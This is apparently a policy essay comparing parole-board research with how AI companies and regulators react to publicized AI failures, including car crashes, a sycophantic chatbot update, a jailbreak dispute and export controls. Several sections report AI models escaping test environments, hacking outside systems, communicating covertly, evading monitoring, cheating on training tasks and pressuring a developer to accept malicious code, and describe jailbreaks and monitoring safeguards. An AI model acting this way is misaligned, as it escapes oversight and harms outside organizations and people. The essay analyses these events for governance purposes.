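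Manoli and colleagues found more mixed results. Their participants read about an assistant, either a chatbot or a person, that deliberately installed malicious software at work as an excuse for falling behind. In the first study, participants thought worse of other assistants of the same kind, and the effect did not differ significantly between chatbots and people. The second study gave the assistant a name and asked about AIs or humans in general. The AI's bad behaviour lowered opinions of AIs in general, but the human's did not have this effect on opinions of humans.

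"All humans" is a poor comparison for parole, though, because it includes the participants and everyone they know. Longoni and colleagues attribute their results to people's tendency to see members of an out-group, a group they don't belong to, as alike, and parolees are an out-group for most people too. Georgia's parole board became stricter with Muslim prisoners after an attack they had no connection to, so people can generalize just as unfairly about other people. An experiment comparing a failed AI model with a parolee who commits a crime would be more useful here than one comparing an algorithm with a civil servant.

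People may react too strongly to a system that has failed. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which about 2,400 people chose whether to bet on forecasts by a statistical model or by a human, either themselves or someone else. The forecasts were about the success of business students or the number of airline passengers in each US state. Human forecasters made 15–29% more error than the model when forecasting student success and 90–97% more when forecasting passenger numbers. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. This held even among people who saw forecasts from both, 83% of whom had seen the model do better. In the first study, confidence in the model on a five-point scale averaged 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen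 only the model's.

Lower confidence may have been reasonable if participants had expected near-perfect forecasts, but they were wrong to choose a human who was worse at forecasting. A developer or regulator could make a similar error by withdrawing a model after a failure without asking whether people will switch to something safer.

This harsher treatment of algorithms may weaken as AI becomes more familiar. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) described a college admissions test in which either a human officer or an algorithm failed to identify 16 of 30 students who would not graduate. When participants read that colleges normally used human officers, 55% still recommended human officers after these mistakes, but only 11% recommended algorithms after the same mistakes. When algorithms were the normal method, 18%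 recommended human officers and 19% recommended algorithms. Participants still judged the algorithm's errors as somewhat more serious, but the gap was less than half as large as when human officers were the norm. People might therefore forgive a failure more readily in an AI service they use every day than in a new one.

People can also react too little. Biswas and colleagues had 240 participants work with a simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, and tracked how accurate they thought it was. Participants changed their estimates in the right direction, but by only about half as much as Bayes' rule required. They also carried their opinions from one task to the next, although the AI's accuracy differed between tasks. If someone's estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task, it was 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. These participants saw a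 series of small errors, and people might react differently to a single publicized disaster.

People's reluctance to follow an algorithm that makes mistakes may not last either. *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use* reports that people followed inaccurate algorithms less than equally inaccurate humans, but that this effect was strongest at first and tended to fade. Developers may be able to make it fade faster by showing that they have fixed the problem. In five experiments with 1,167 participants, *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) found that people used algorithms more when they were labeled as improving over time.

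All these participants judged advice or fictional cases, and none had to decide whether to release an AI model. The experiments are therefore better evidence of the public reaction developers must anticipate than of what developers will do.

### What the parole evidence predicts for AI

If AI developers behave like parole boards and bail judges, they will probably react more to publicity than to severity. When two failures are equally serious and reveal the same kind of flaw, the one that gets more press coverage would then probably lead to more restrictions.

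Restrictions are also likely to spread too far. After a man on parole from life sentences committed a crime, Massachusetts paroled fewer people from its county jails. Similarly, a developer whose model gives dangerous chemistry advice might restrict medical questions as well. Judging whether that is an overreaction would require checking whether the same safeguard covers both subjects, since a flaw in a shared safeguard can justify a broad response.

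The parole and bail evidence suggests that new laws or personnel reduce releases for longer than nervousness does. Bail judges soon returned to their usual release rates after a shocking case, whereas Alabama's parole rate was still low years after the state overhauled its board. A developer that becomes stricter after a failure should therefore drift back within months, unless the failure leads to new legislation, different managers or a new written policy. A sudden withdrawal does not by itself show that the developer overreacted. Restrictions that stayed in place after engineers had found and fixed the cause, or that were lifted before then, would be more telling.

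Developers with better tests should make narrower changes. After Pennsylvania's parole board received better forecasts, it changed whom it paroled more than how many people it paroled. A developer that can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones should be able to block the dangerous ones and keep the model available, while one with poor tests would have to restrict every user. The bail study's comparison of better and worse judges tentatively supports this.

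Official backing should make release more likely even when it adds no information about risk. Kentucky's judges became more lenient in borderline cases once they had a recommendation to point to. Developers should be more likely to release a borderline AI model if an outside evaluator has approved it or a written policy clearly permits it.

Many publicized failures should have no detectable effect on later releases, as in Colorado after the murder of its prisons chief.

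Parole research offers the least guidance on how profit affects release decisions. The closest parallel is prison crowding, which makes it harder to keep holding someone. If lost sales work the same way, developers would probably accept more risk when a rival's new model makes waiting more expensive, and their caution after a failure would probably fade faster than a parole board's. A developer that stayed strict for years while losing customers to rivals would be evidence against this prediction.

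## How AI companies and regulators responded to publicized failures

When an AI failure reaches the news, the company involved usually gives no official explanation. The best-known cases, in which a company withdrew a product or a regulator suspended a permit, are therefore not typical.

### The usual response

The AI Incident Database collects news reports of harm or near-harm involving AI systems. In 2023 its editors began tagging reports that contained an official response from the organization responsible. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed all 962 incidents in the database as of March 2025. The editors had tagged 163 of the 4,743 reports, and these covered 48 incidents, but only five of the 163 were official statements from an organization that had built or used the system. The others mostly recorded reactions from victims, parents or legislators,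 or comments that a journalist or regulator had obtained privately, in which companies often blamed someone else.

Richards and colleagues examined official statements about AI failures and found that they promised improvement without explaining what the company had learned or would do differently. The statements included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch in 2016, and a report on a security robot that had hit a toddler in a shopping centre.

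In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) used software to search for keywords in reports of 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, drawn from the same database. They left out scams and other deliberate misuse. In 57.5% of incidents they found evidence that someone had recalled, suspended or shut down the system, usually after harm had occurred and outsiders had applied pressure. Outsiders such as journalists, users and regulators had discovered 95% of the incidents. In 77.1% there was no sign of the continuous monitoring that the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

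The keyword method is crude. Articles about a campaigner demanding that a company suspend its system use much the same words as articles about the company suspending it, so 57.5% could be too high. The method can also miss monitoring that no journalist mentions. Mumtaz and colleagues report far better compliance with the monitoring rule when the company had found the problem itself (87.5% against 5.3%), but this is partly circular because they used how an incident came to light as evidence of monitoring.

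A database built from news reports also leaves out the failures nobody wrote about. Suppose companies withdraw a system after 60% of publicized failures and 5% of the rest, and one failure in twenty is publicized. The database would show a withdrawal rate of 60%, but the rate across all failures would be about 8%.

Researchers also can't use the database to test whether more publicity brings a stronger response, as the parole evidence would predict, because the number of reports on an incident often depends on how long a single volunteer kept searching. Richards and colleagues, who explain this limitation, found tentative signs that the victim's identity affects the response. Microsoft opened a formal investigation within a month when one of its systems harmed an organization, whereas ordinary users tended to get a blog post or less.

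### Uber's fatal crash

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. Uber immediately stopped testing on public roads, and eight days later Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test in the state.

The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in November 2019. The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software did not account for pedestrians outside crosswalks and repeatedly changed its classification of her. Uber had set the manufacturer's emergency braking to be off whenever its own system was driving. The employee behind the wheel was watching a video on a phone, and Uber had earlier cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

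The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven. Uber's self-driving cars had covered roughly 3 million miles, so if they had been as safe as human drivers, the chance of at least one death would have been about 3.5%. A single death was therefore fairly strong evidence against Uber's programme, much stronger than one murder by a parolee is against a parole board that has released thousands of people. The investigation added to that evidence because the faulty software and weak supervision it found were not confined to one car.

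Uber's complete stop therefore passes the size test, and Arizona's ban passes the scope test because it applied only to Uber. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, kept testing in the state. Uber also had new safeguards to justify ending its stop. When it returned to the road in Pittsburgh in December 2018, each car had two employees inside and the manufacturer's emergency braking switched on.

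Arizona's response was also too small because banning Uber did nothing about any rival that might have been just as careless. The Safety Board listed the state's weak oversight as a contributing factor and recommended that Arizona require every developer to submit a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators before testing. At least the public learned what had gone wrong. Richards and colleagues cite an analysis that identified 24 sources of risk from the published reports on this crash, and they note that most incidents in the database have no such reports.

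### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it began to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. The department later said Cruise had shown it a video that ended at the first stop, and that it did not see the rest until 13 October. Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that employees had intended the video to show officials the dragging and had not told them about it, and that connection problems had interfered with some showings. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits because the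 cars posed an unreasonable risk and the company had misrepresented safety information.

For eleven days after learning that a Cruise car had hit a pedestrian, the California Department of Motor Vehicles let the company keep operating. On 13 October it learned both that the car had dragged her and that Cruise had not disclosed this, so the timing can't show which mattered more in its later decision to suspend the company. Later penalties suggest that the omission mattered more. Cruise paid $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator over incomplete crash reports and $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false one.

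Withholding information also justifies a broader reaction than the crash itself does. The dragging revealed a specific flaw in how the cars behaved after a collision, which Cruise could fix with a software update that it sent to all 950 of its cars. Leaving the dragging out of its crash report cast doubt on everything else Cruise had told regulators, so their estimate of its overall risk should become higher and less certain. That doubt applied only to Cruise, so California was right to leave Waymo's permits alone.

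Waymo researchers compared crashes over the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They reported 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 92% fewer crashes injuring pedestrians. Waymo was assessing its own cars, and the distance is too short to compare deaths, since human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one fatal crash in that many miles. Still, if the injury figures are even roughly right, banning all driverless cars after the Cruise crash would have led to more serious injuries.

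A good overall record can also hide a particular flaw. In October 2025 the federal road safety regulator began investigating Waymo after one of its cars drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. School officials in Austin, Texas, reported about twenty similar violations, some of them after Waymo had updated its software to prevent them. Waymo issued a recall in December. The regulator opened another investigation in January 2026 after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries.

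The regulator did not order Waymo's cars off the road when it opened either investigation. That was reasonable given the injury record, but the response to the school bus violations may have been too small. Every car ran the same software, and the first fix had not fully worked. Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were getting on and off buses, and the company declined. That pause would have covered only the situation in which the cars were failing, and it could have ended once a new fix was shown to work.

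### The flattering chatbot

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot flatter its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour had produced good results, as had its A/B tests, which compare the responses of users given the new version with those of users who keep the old one. But some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time without creating a test for it. It launched the update on the strength of the positive results, allowing them,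 as the programmer Simon Willison put it, to "overrule those vibe checks" (Willison (2025)).

The bail research described earlier found that judges who departed from an algorithm's advice usually made worse choices. In OpenAI's case, the people were right and the measurements were wrong. The bail algorithm was built to predict the outcome judges cared about, but OpenAI's tests did not measure flattery. A/B tests and users' thumbs-up ratings could even reward it, since people tend to like a chatbot that agrees with them. The Decoder reports that training on the thumbs-up ratings weakened earlier safeguards against excessive agreeableness.

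OpenAI responded by making problems with a model's behaviour a reason to block a launch, as other safety risks already were, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*. The company also committed to acting on testers' impressions even when A/B tests look good.

OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT‑4o update was proportionate. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and they were all exposed to the same flaw. They lost little when OpenAI restored the previous version, so the company had no need to wait for proof of serious harm. The new launch rule covers much more than flattery, but the weakness it addresses was also broader, because a company that had no test for one known behaviour problem may lack tests for others.

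It is harder to say whether the rule passes the tests of consistency and persistence. OpenAI did not say how much flattery, or how many uneasy testers, would stop a launch, so outsiders would struggle to notice if it applied the rule unevenly. The company clearly reacted too little before the launch, when its own testers' doubts were reason to spend a few more days checking.

### Models that left their test environments

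In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for answers to difficult hacking exercises, which they were attempting with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. Many copies, working as agents that can take actions on a computer, reached the internet and shared what they found with one another. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release.

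OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes warnings the company missed. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team fixed the weaknesses it knew about, and the tests resumed within days, but the leaders handling the outage did not realize how the agents had been communicating. The agents found new routes out and broke into Hugging Face the same week. OpenAI detected the activity on 19 July and disclosed its role two days later.

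The response in early July was too small because it dealt with an outage, while the more important evidence was that the test environment could not contain the models. As in the earlier near-miss example, nobody outside the company had been hurt yet, but the estimated risk of the next test should have risen sharply.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). The company found three in which its Claude models had gained access to outside organizations' systems. An outside testing firm had run the exercises, and because of a misunderstanding with Anthropic, the models had internet access even though they had been told they did not. The older models continued after finding evidence that they were on the real internet, while the newest one stopped.

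Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, but even a rate that low can add up because developers run these tests in enormous numbers. In August Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. The review was still the right kind of reaction to another company's failure, because Anthropic checked its models rather than assuming that they did or didn't share OpenAI's problem.

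Other developers and testers reported similar behaviour. A Meta model that was supposed to attack a fictitious company broke into a real one whose website used the same name, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the British government's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models. In one case, an Anthropic model created online profiles and used them to press a software developer to accept malicious code, but the developer refused.

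### What changed in testing and release

OpenAI locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible and paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company also made lasting changes. Automated monitors must now read the reasoning of its most capable models whenever those models use tools in this kind of training or in tests. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. New rules also clarify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

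These measures match the failure well. OpenAI had been monitoring much of its training and most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests in which models practised hacking with reduced safeguards. This fails the consistency test because the company watched some of its riskiest work less closely than its routine work. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic because the company improved its monitoring after studying this incident.

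Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes similar changes. The company paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It then built software that blocks attempts to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers now have to check before each test that the environment is sealed, state in the instructions what the model may not touch, and watch the run live. They should also confirm that each exercise has a solution. OpenAI's experience suggests why this matters, since 93% of the tasks its agents discussed among themselves came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

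Both companies lifted restrictions as they put new safeguards in place, not when news coverage faded. By the end of August, Anthropic had restarted its hacking tests and most of its reinforcement learning, but some high-risk training was still awaiting manual review. This meets the persistence test, although the companies themselves decided when the safeguards were good enough.

Anthropic had also tightened some of its practices before any of this became public. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them, including tasks that models could complete by cheating. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Looking only at the months after July would overstate how much the incidents contributed to the company's caution. But the spring effort had overlooked tests run by outside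 firms, where the July incidents occurred.

The companies changed how they trained and tested models much more than what they offered the public. This was partly justified, since OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into computer systems during these exercises could fall more than a hundredfold when it used ChatGPT's normal instructions and setup. Anthropic's new rules for testers also do not apply to customers using models with safeguards. In September, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5.

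The hundredfold difference is less reassuring if the safeguards can fail. A model that attacks outside systems without safeguards is more dangerous if someone steals it, jailbreaks it or accidentally runs it in the wrong setting. The incidents were therefore also evidence about whether such models are safe to release, and changing only the test environments would have been too narrow a response. OpenAI went further and imposed stricter requirements on its models' behaviour throughout their development. It is also training them to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents. Researchers quoted in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) agree that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents.

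Pausing tests also has a drawback, because Anthropic and OpenAI reduced the safeguards on these models to learn how dangerous they could be. A developer that ran fewer such tests would have fewer embarrassing incidents but would know less about a model before releasing it. A long halt to outside testing would have made the next release decision worse, but Anthropic's pause was short enough to avoid most of this problem.

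### Tens of thousands of incidents

The number of known incidents grew quickly that autumn. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had behaved in ways outside evaluators would consider problematic. Some models had tried to get around safeguards or avoid monitoring, and others had left test environments. OpenAI's agents had also posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online and breached an Australian government website. OpenAI announced that it was again pausing training of its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

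A total in the tens of thousands is hard to interpret without knowing how many runs produced it. Mills notes that companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, including some designed to make a model misbehave. For example, in an experiment where Claude Opus 5.5 could complete its task only by leaving its test environment, it tried to leave in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts. The tens of thousands of cases also include both failed and successful attempts, and most were not known to have caused any harm.

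Estimates of the risk should therefore not rise in proportion to the count. A few cases deserve much more weight than the rest. The leaked images and the breached website affected people outside the companies, and they undermined the view of some at OpenAI that Hugging Face had been a one-off. According to CTech, sources had told Reuters in July that the further incidents OpenAI was finding were limited in scope and that no agent was believed to have left the company's network. By September the evidence had changed, which was a good reason for a second pause, even though Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still considered Hugging Face the most severe case.

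### The European response

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for the most capable models on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. The timing makes it hard to tell how much the Commission's next steps were a reaction to the incidents. Later that month it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory move under the law (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). A spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright (The Star, 2026, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*). The Commission would probably have sent some of these questions anyway, because copyright has nothing to do with models leaving test environments.

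It was reasonable to question 30 companies after incidents at a few of them, because the others could easily have had the same weakness in their testing, and an information request burdens a company far less than a fine or a ban. Restricting all 30 companies' models would have needed a stronger justification.

The Commission then focused on the two companies with the best-documented incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the EU's AI Office reportedly considered them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On 9 October, the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific advisers to discuss incidents in which people had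 lost control of models.

By early December the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales if it finds a violation.

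The AI Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and the models escaped during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the Act applies there. If those lawyers are right, European rules cover a model once it is on sale but not during internal research, when developers run it with the fewest safeguards. The response would then be inadequate, even if the possible fines are large. More than four months after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI and Anthropic were still deciding for themselves when their tests were safe to restart.

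A heavy fine could also be a mistake if the Commission ignored how the incidents came to light. California punished Cruise partly for withholding information, which gave other companies a reason to report their crashes fully. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records and then published them. If the Commission fined it as heavily as a company that had hidden the same facts, other developers would have less reason to search. The Commission could avoid this by basing any penalty on the poor precautions before the tests and on gaps in what the companies told it, and by being more lenient with companies that disclosed incidents promptly.

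## Government demands to restrict or loosen AI models

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw a model, the first time it had done this to any AI company, after a report that researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards. Two weeks later it asked a rival company to delay a model that was not yet on sale. Earlier in the year the administration had punished Anthropic for refusing to loosen its limits on military use of its models. Each demand targeted a different standard, and none fully succeeded.

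### Mythos, Fable and the executive order

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, introduced in April 2026, can find unknown security flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. The company thought it too dangerous for the public and chose a staged release, in which a small approved group gets a model first and access widens later. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the programme began with 12 American technology and financial firms, which were to repair their own software before hackers found the same flaws. About 40 more American software companies then joined, in consultation with US security agencies.

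On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on reviewing AI models. Its main provision requires federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access (S&P Global, 2026). The order also rules out compulsory licences or clearance, as a White House official stressed in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). Agencies had until August to create a formal process for assessing models' hacking abilities, so there was no settled procedure when the first dispute broke out ten days after the signing.

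Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave approved partners Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and released Fable 5 to everyone. In Fable 5, classifiers (separate AI systems that watch for risky requests) pass anything suspicious to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic estimated in its launch announcement that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

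In the announcement, Anthropic said outside researchers had spent over 1,000 hours testing these safeguards for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks, and had found none. But Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test, and Anthropic wrote that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible. The company therefore released Fable expecting people to find some jailbreaks.

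### The shutdown

Researchers at Amazon found a way to jailbreak Fable within days and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told White House officials and then the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources say the subject came up on a call arranged for something else, but a source in Cai and Haslett's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (2026) says Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason not to exaggerate the problem. Jassy also told Bessent that the hacking abilities of all the leading developers' models were a concern. CyberScoop reports that another researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable.

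Senior officials met on Friday morning and asked to speak with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, around noon. In three calls that afternoon, Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and much less dangerous than a universal jailbreak. The officials, who had shown Amazon's findings to the National Security Agency (NSA), were not persuaded and urged the company to withdraw the model voluntarily. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by 10 p.m. both models were offline.

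The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobeying. American citizens could in theory have kept using the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone.

### The government's reasons

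Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Harvard Law Review's legal essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, but the order covered foreigners from every country. It adds that the letter did not explain what the models would help a military intelligence service do. The essay also doubts that answering a foreigner's question over the internet counts as an export.

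David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, publicly gave a different reason. He wrote that Amodei had dismissed the jailbreak as minor and refused to fix it. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused (*They screwed us*, 2026).

Officials had also been arguing with Anthropic over who was using Mythos. Some weeks earlier, the administration had approved a list of 111 more organizations, then learned of about 50 others. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China, and Anthropic cut off its access when asked. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable's launch. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* concludes that Amazon's report was the last straw. But Anthropic told Albergotti that nobody from the White House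 had mentioned Chinese access during the jailbreak talks (*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, 2026).

If the NSA already wanted controls, the jailbreak may explain their timing better than it explains the decision itself. Similarly, the parole grant rate in Massachusetts had begun to fall before the murder that people blame for the decline.

Fear of blame may also have played a part. One official complained to Axios about having defended the company to sceptical colleagues: "Some of us said it was time to give them a chance." Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. If hackers had used Fable in a serious attack, the officials who trusted the company would have had to answer for it. But a single anonymous remark is weak evidence of motive, and an official who felt misled about the safeguards would also have had a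 good reason to trust Anthropic less.

It is unclear how much technical work went into the decision. The NSA saw Amazon's findings, but it had reportedly already been asking for controls. At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, denied that the letter was "based on a phone call" and said it was based on an evaluation of the risks. When asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. His answer did not make clear whether CAISI had tested the jailbreak before Lutnick sent the letter. Kessler also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not reviewed the decision, and said the law did not require them to.

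### What the jailbreak added

Anthropic's defence is based on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to that already posed by other available systems. If an attacker could get the same help elsewhere, withdrawing Fable would inconvenience its users without stopping the attack.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same night, said that the demonstration had found only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, were among those that could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku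 4.5. Kimi's success particularly weakens the reason given in Lutnick's letter, because a Chinese intelligence service would have little need for Fable to do something a Chinese model can do.

The best reply is that a demonstration shows only the minimum a jailbreak can do. Fable has all of Mythos 5's abilities behind its classifiers, so someone who bypasses them to do something harmless might later bypass them to do something terrible. How much this should worry officials depends on how common such harmless bypasses are.

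Suppose they thought there was a 5% chance that Fable's safeguards were weak enough to expose its most dangerous abilities. If the safeguards are weak, testers will certainly find a narrow jailbreak within days. If they are strong, testers will still find one 80% of the time, because nobody knows how to prevent narrow jailbreaks entirely. Finding one then raises the chance that the safeguards are weak to

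0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.8),

or about 6%. Now suppose the testers had instead got Fable to carry out an attack that only a Mythos-class model could manage. If that would happen 50% of the time with weak safeguards and 2% of the time with strong ones, the chance of weak safeguards would jump to about 57%. Officials needed to know which of these Amazon had found, and everything Anthropic has published points to the first.

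Anthropic was judging its own product, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. Some specialists quoted by CyberScoop said nobody had shown that the jailbreak gave access to dangerous new capabilities. However, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, treated the jailbreak's severity as unresolved two weeks after the shutdown. The administration may have unpublished evidence.

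A brief suspension of a hosted model like Fable would still have been easy to defend, and repeating the demonstration on a few older models need not take long. But Fable stayed offline for almost three weeks, which, on the public evidence, was too long for a narrow jailbreak.

The order was also too broad if the jailbreak was the reason for it. Mythos 5's users already had the model without its cybersecurity safeguards, so a way around Fable's safeguards gave them nothing new. Only concern about who had access to Mythos could justify restricting it, and a shorter customer list would have addressed that concern.

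### The return of Mythos and Fable

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, but the talks had stalled by the next day. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass. By 18 June the two sides were working on a deal that would include a joint method for judging how dangerous a jailbreak is.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) puts the list at more than a hundred companies and some government agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change it "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Four days later the department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned to the public on 1 July. Mythos had fewer safeguards than Fable, but it came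 back first because officials had vetted its users and could not vet Fable's.

According to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, Lutnick wrote in his final letter that Anthropic had agreed in exchange to look for and address security risks in the models, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on standards and releases for these and future models. Anthropic separately promised to give officials earlier access to major new models and their safeguards.

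Fable returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but Anthropic has not said how many more. The increase can't be worked out from the launch figure of under 5%, which counts sessions rather than requests and includes biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model. Some of the blocked requests were also presumably harmful. If the new classifier affected one more session in a hundred, a programmer who opens 20 sessions a week would run into it about once every five weeks and get an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. That would be a minor inconvenience for most people, but it would affect security staff more because their legitimate work looks most like hacking.

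Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the suspension and agreed that they are extraordinarily strong. Anthropic is the only source for CAISI's verdict. If its account is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that officials had considered too weak to leave in use.

The dispute was over how well a public model must resist jailbreaks. Anthropic held that jailbreaks should either be narrow or require very large resources to find, with monitoring to catch those that succeed. Officials reportedly wanted no jailbreaks at all, but the Commerce Department let Fable return even though Anthropic still maintained on 30 June that perfect resistance is probably impossible. Officials did get wider blocking, which lowers the chance of harm but does not show that anyone now accepts less risk. The procedural changes are more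 lasting because the commitments on early access and reporting also apply to future Anthropic models.

### OpenAI's staged release

Before Fable was back, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. On 24 June Sam Altman told staff that the government wanted the model to go first to a short list of trusted partners and would be "approving access customer by customer". The request came out of talks with the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

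OpenAI agreed, and *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the preview began on 26 June with around 20 organizations. The company called the arrangement a short-term step in a statement quoted in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). It argued that such a process should not become the norm because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. Altman did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

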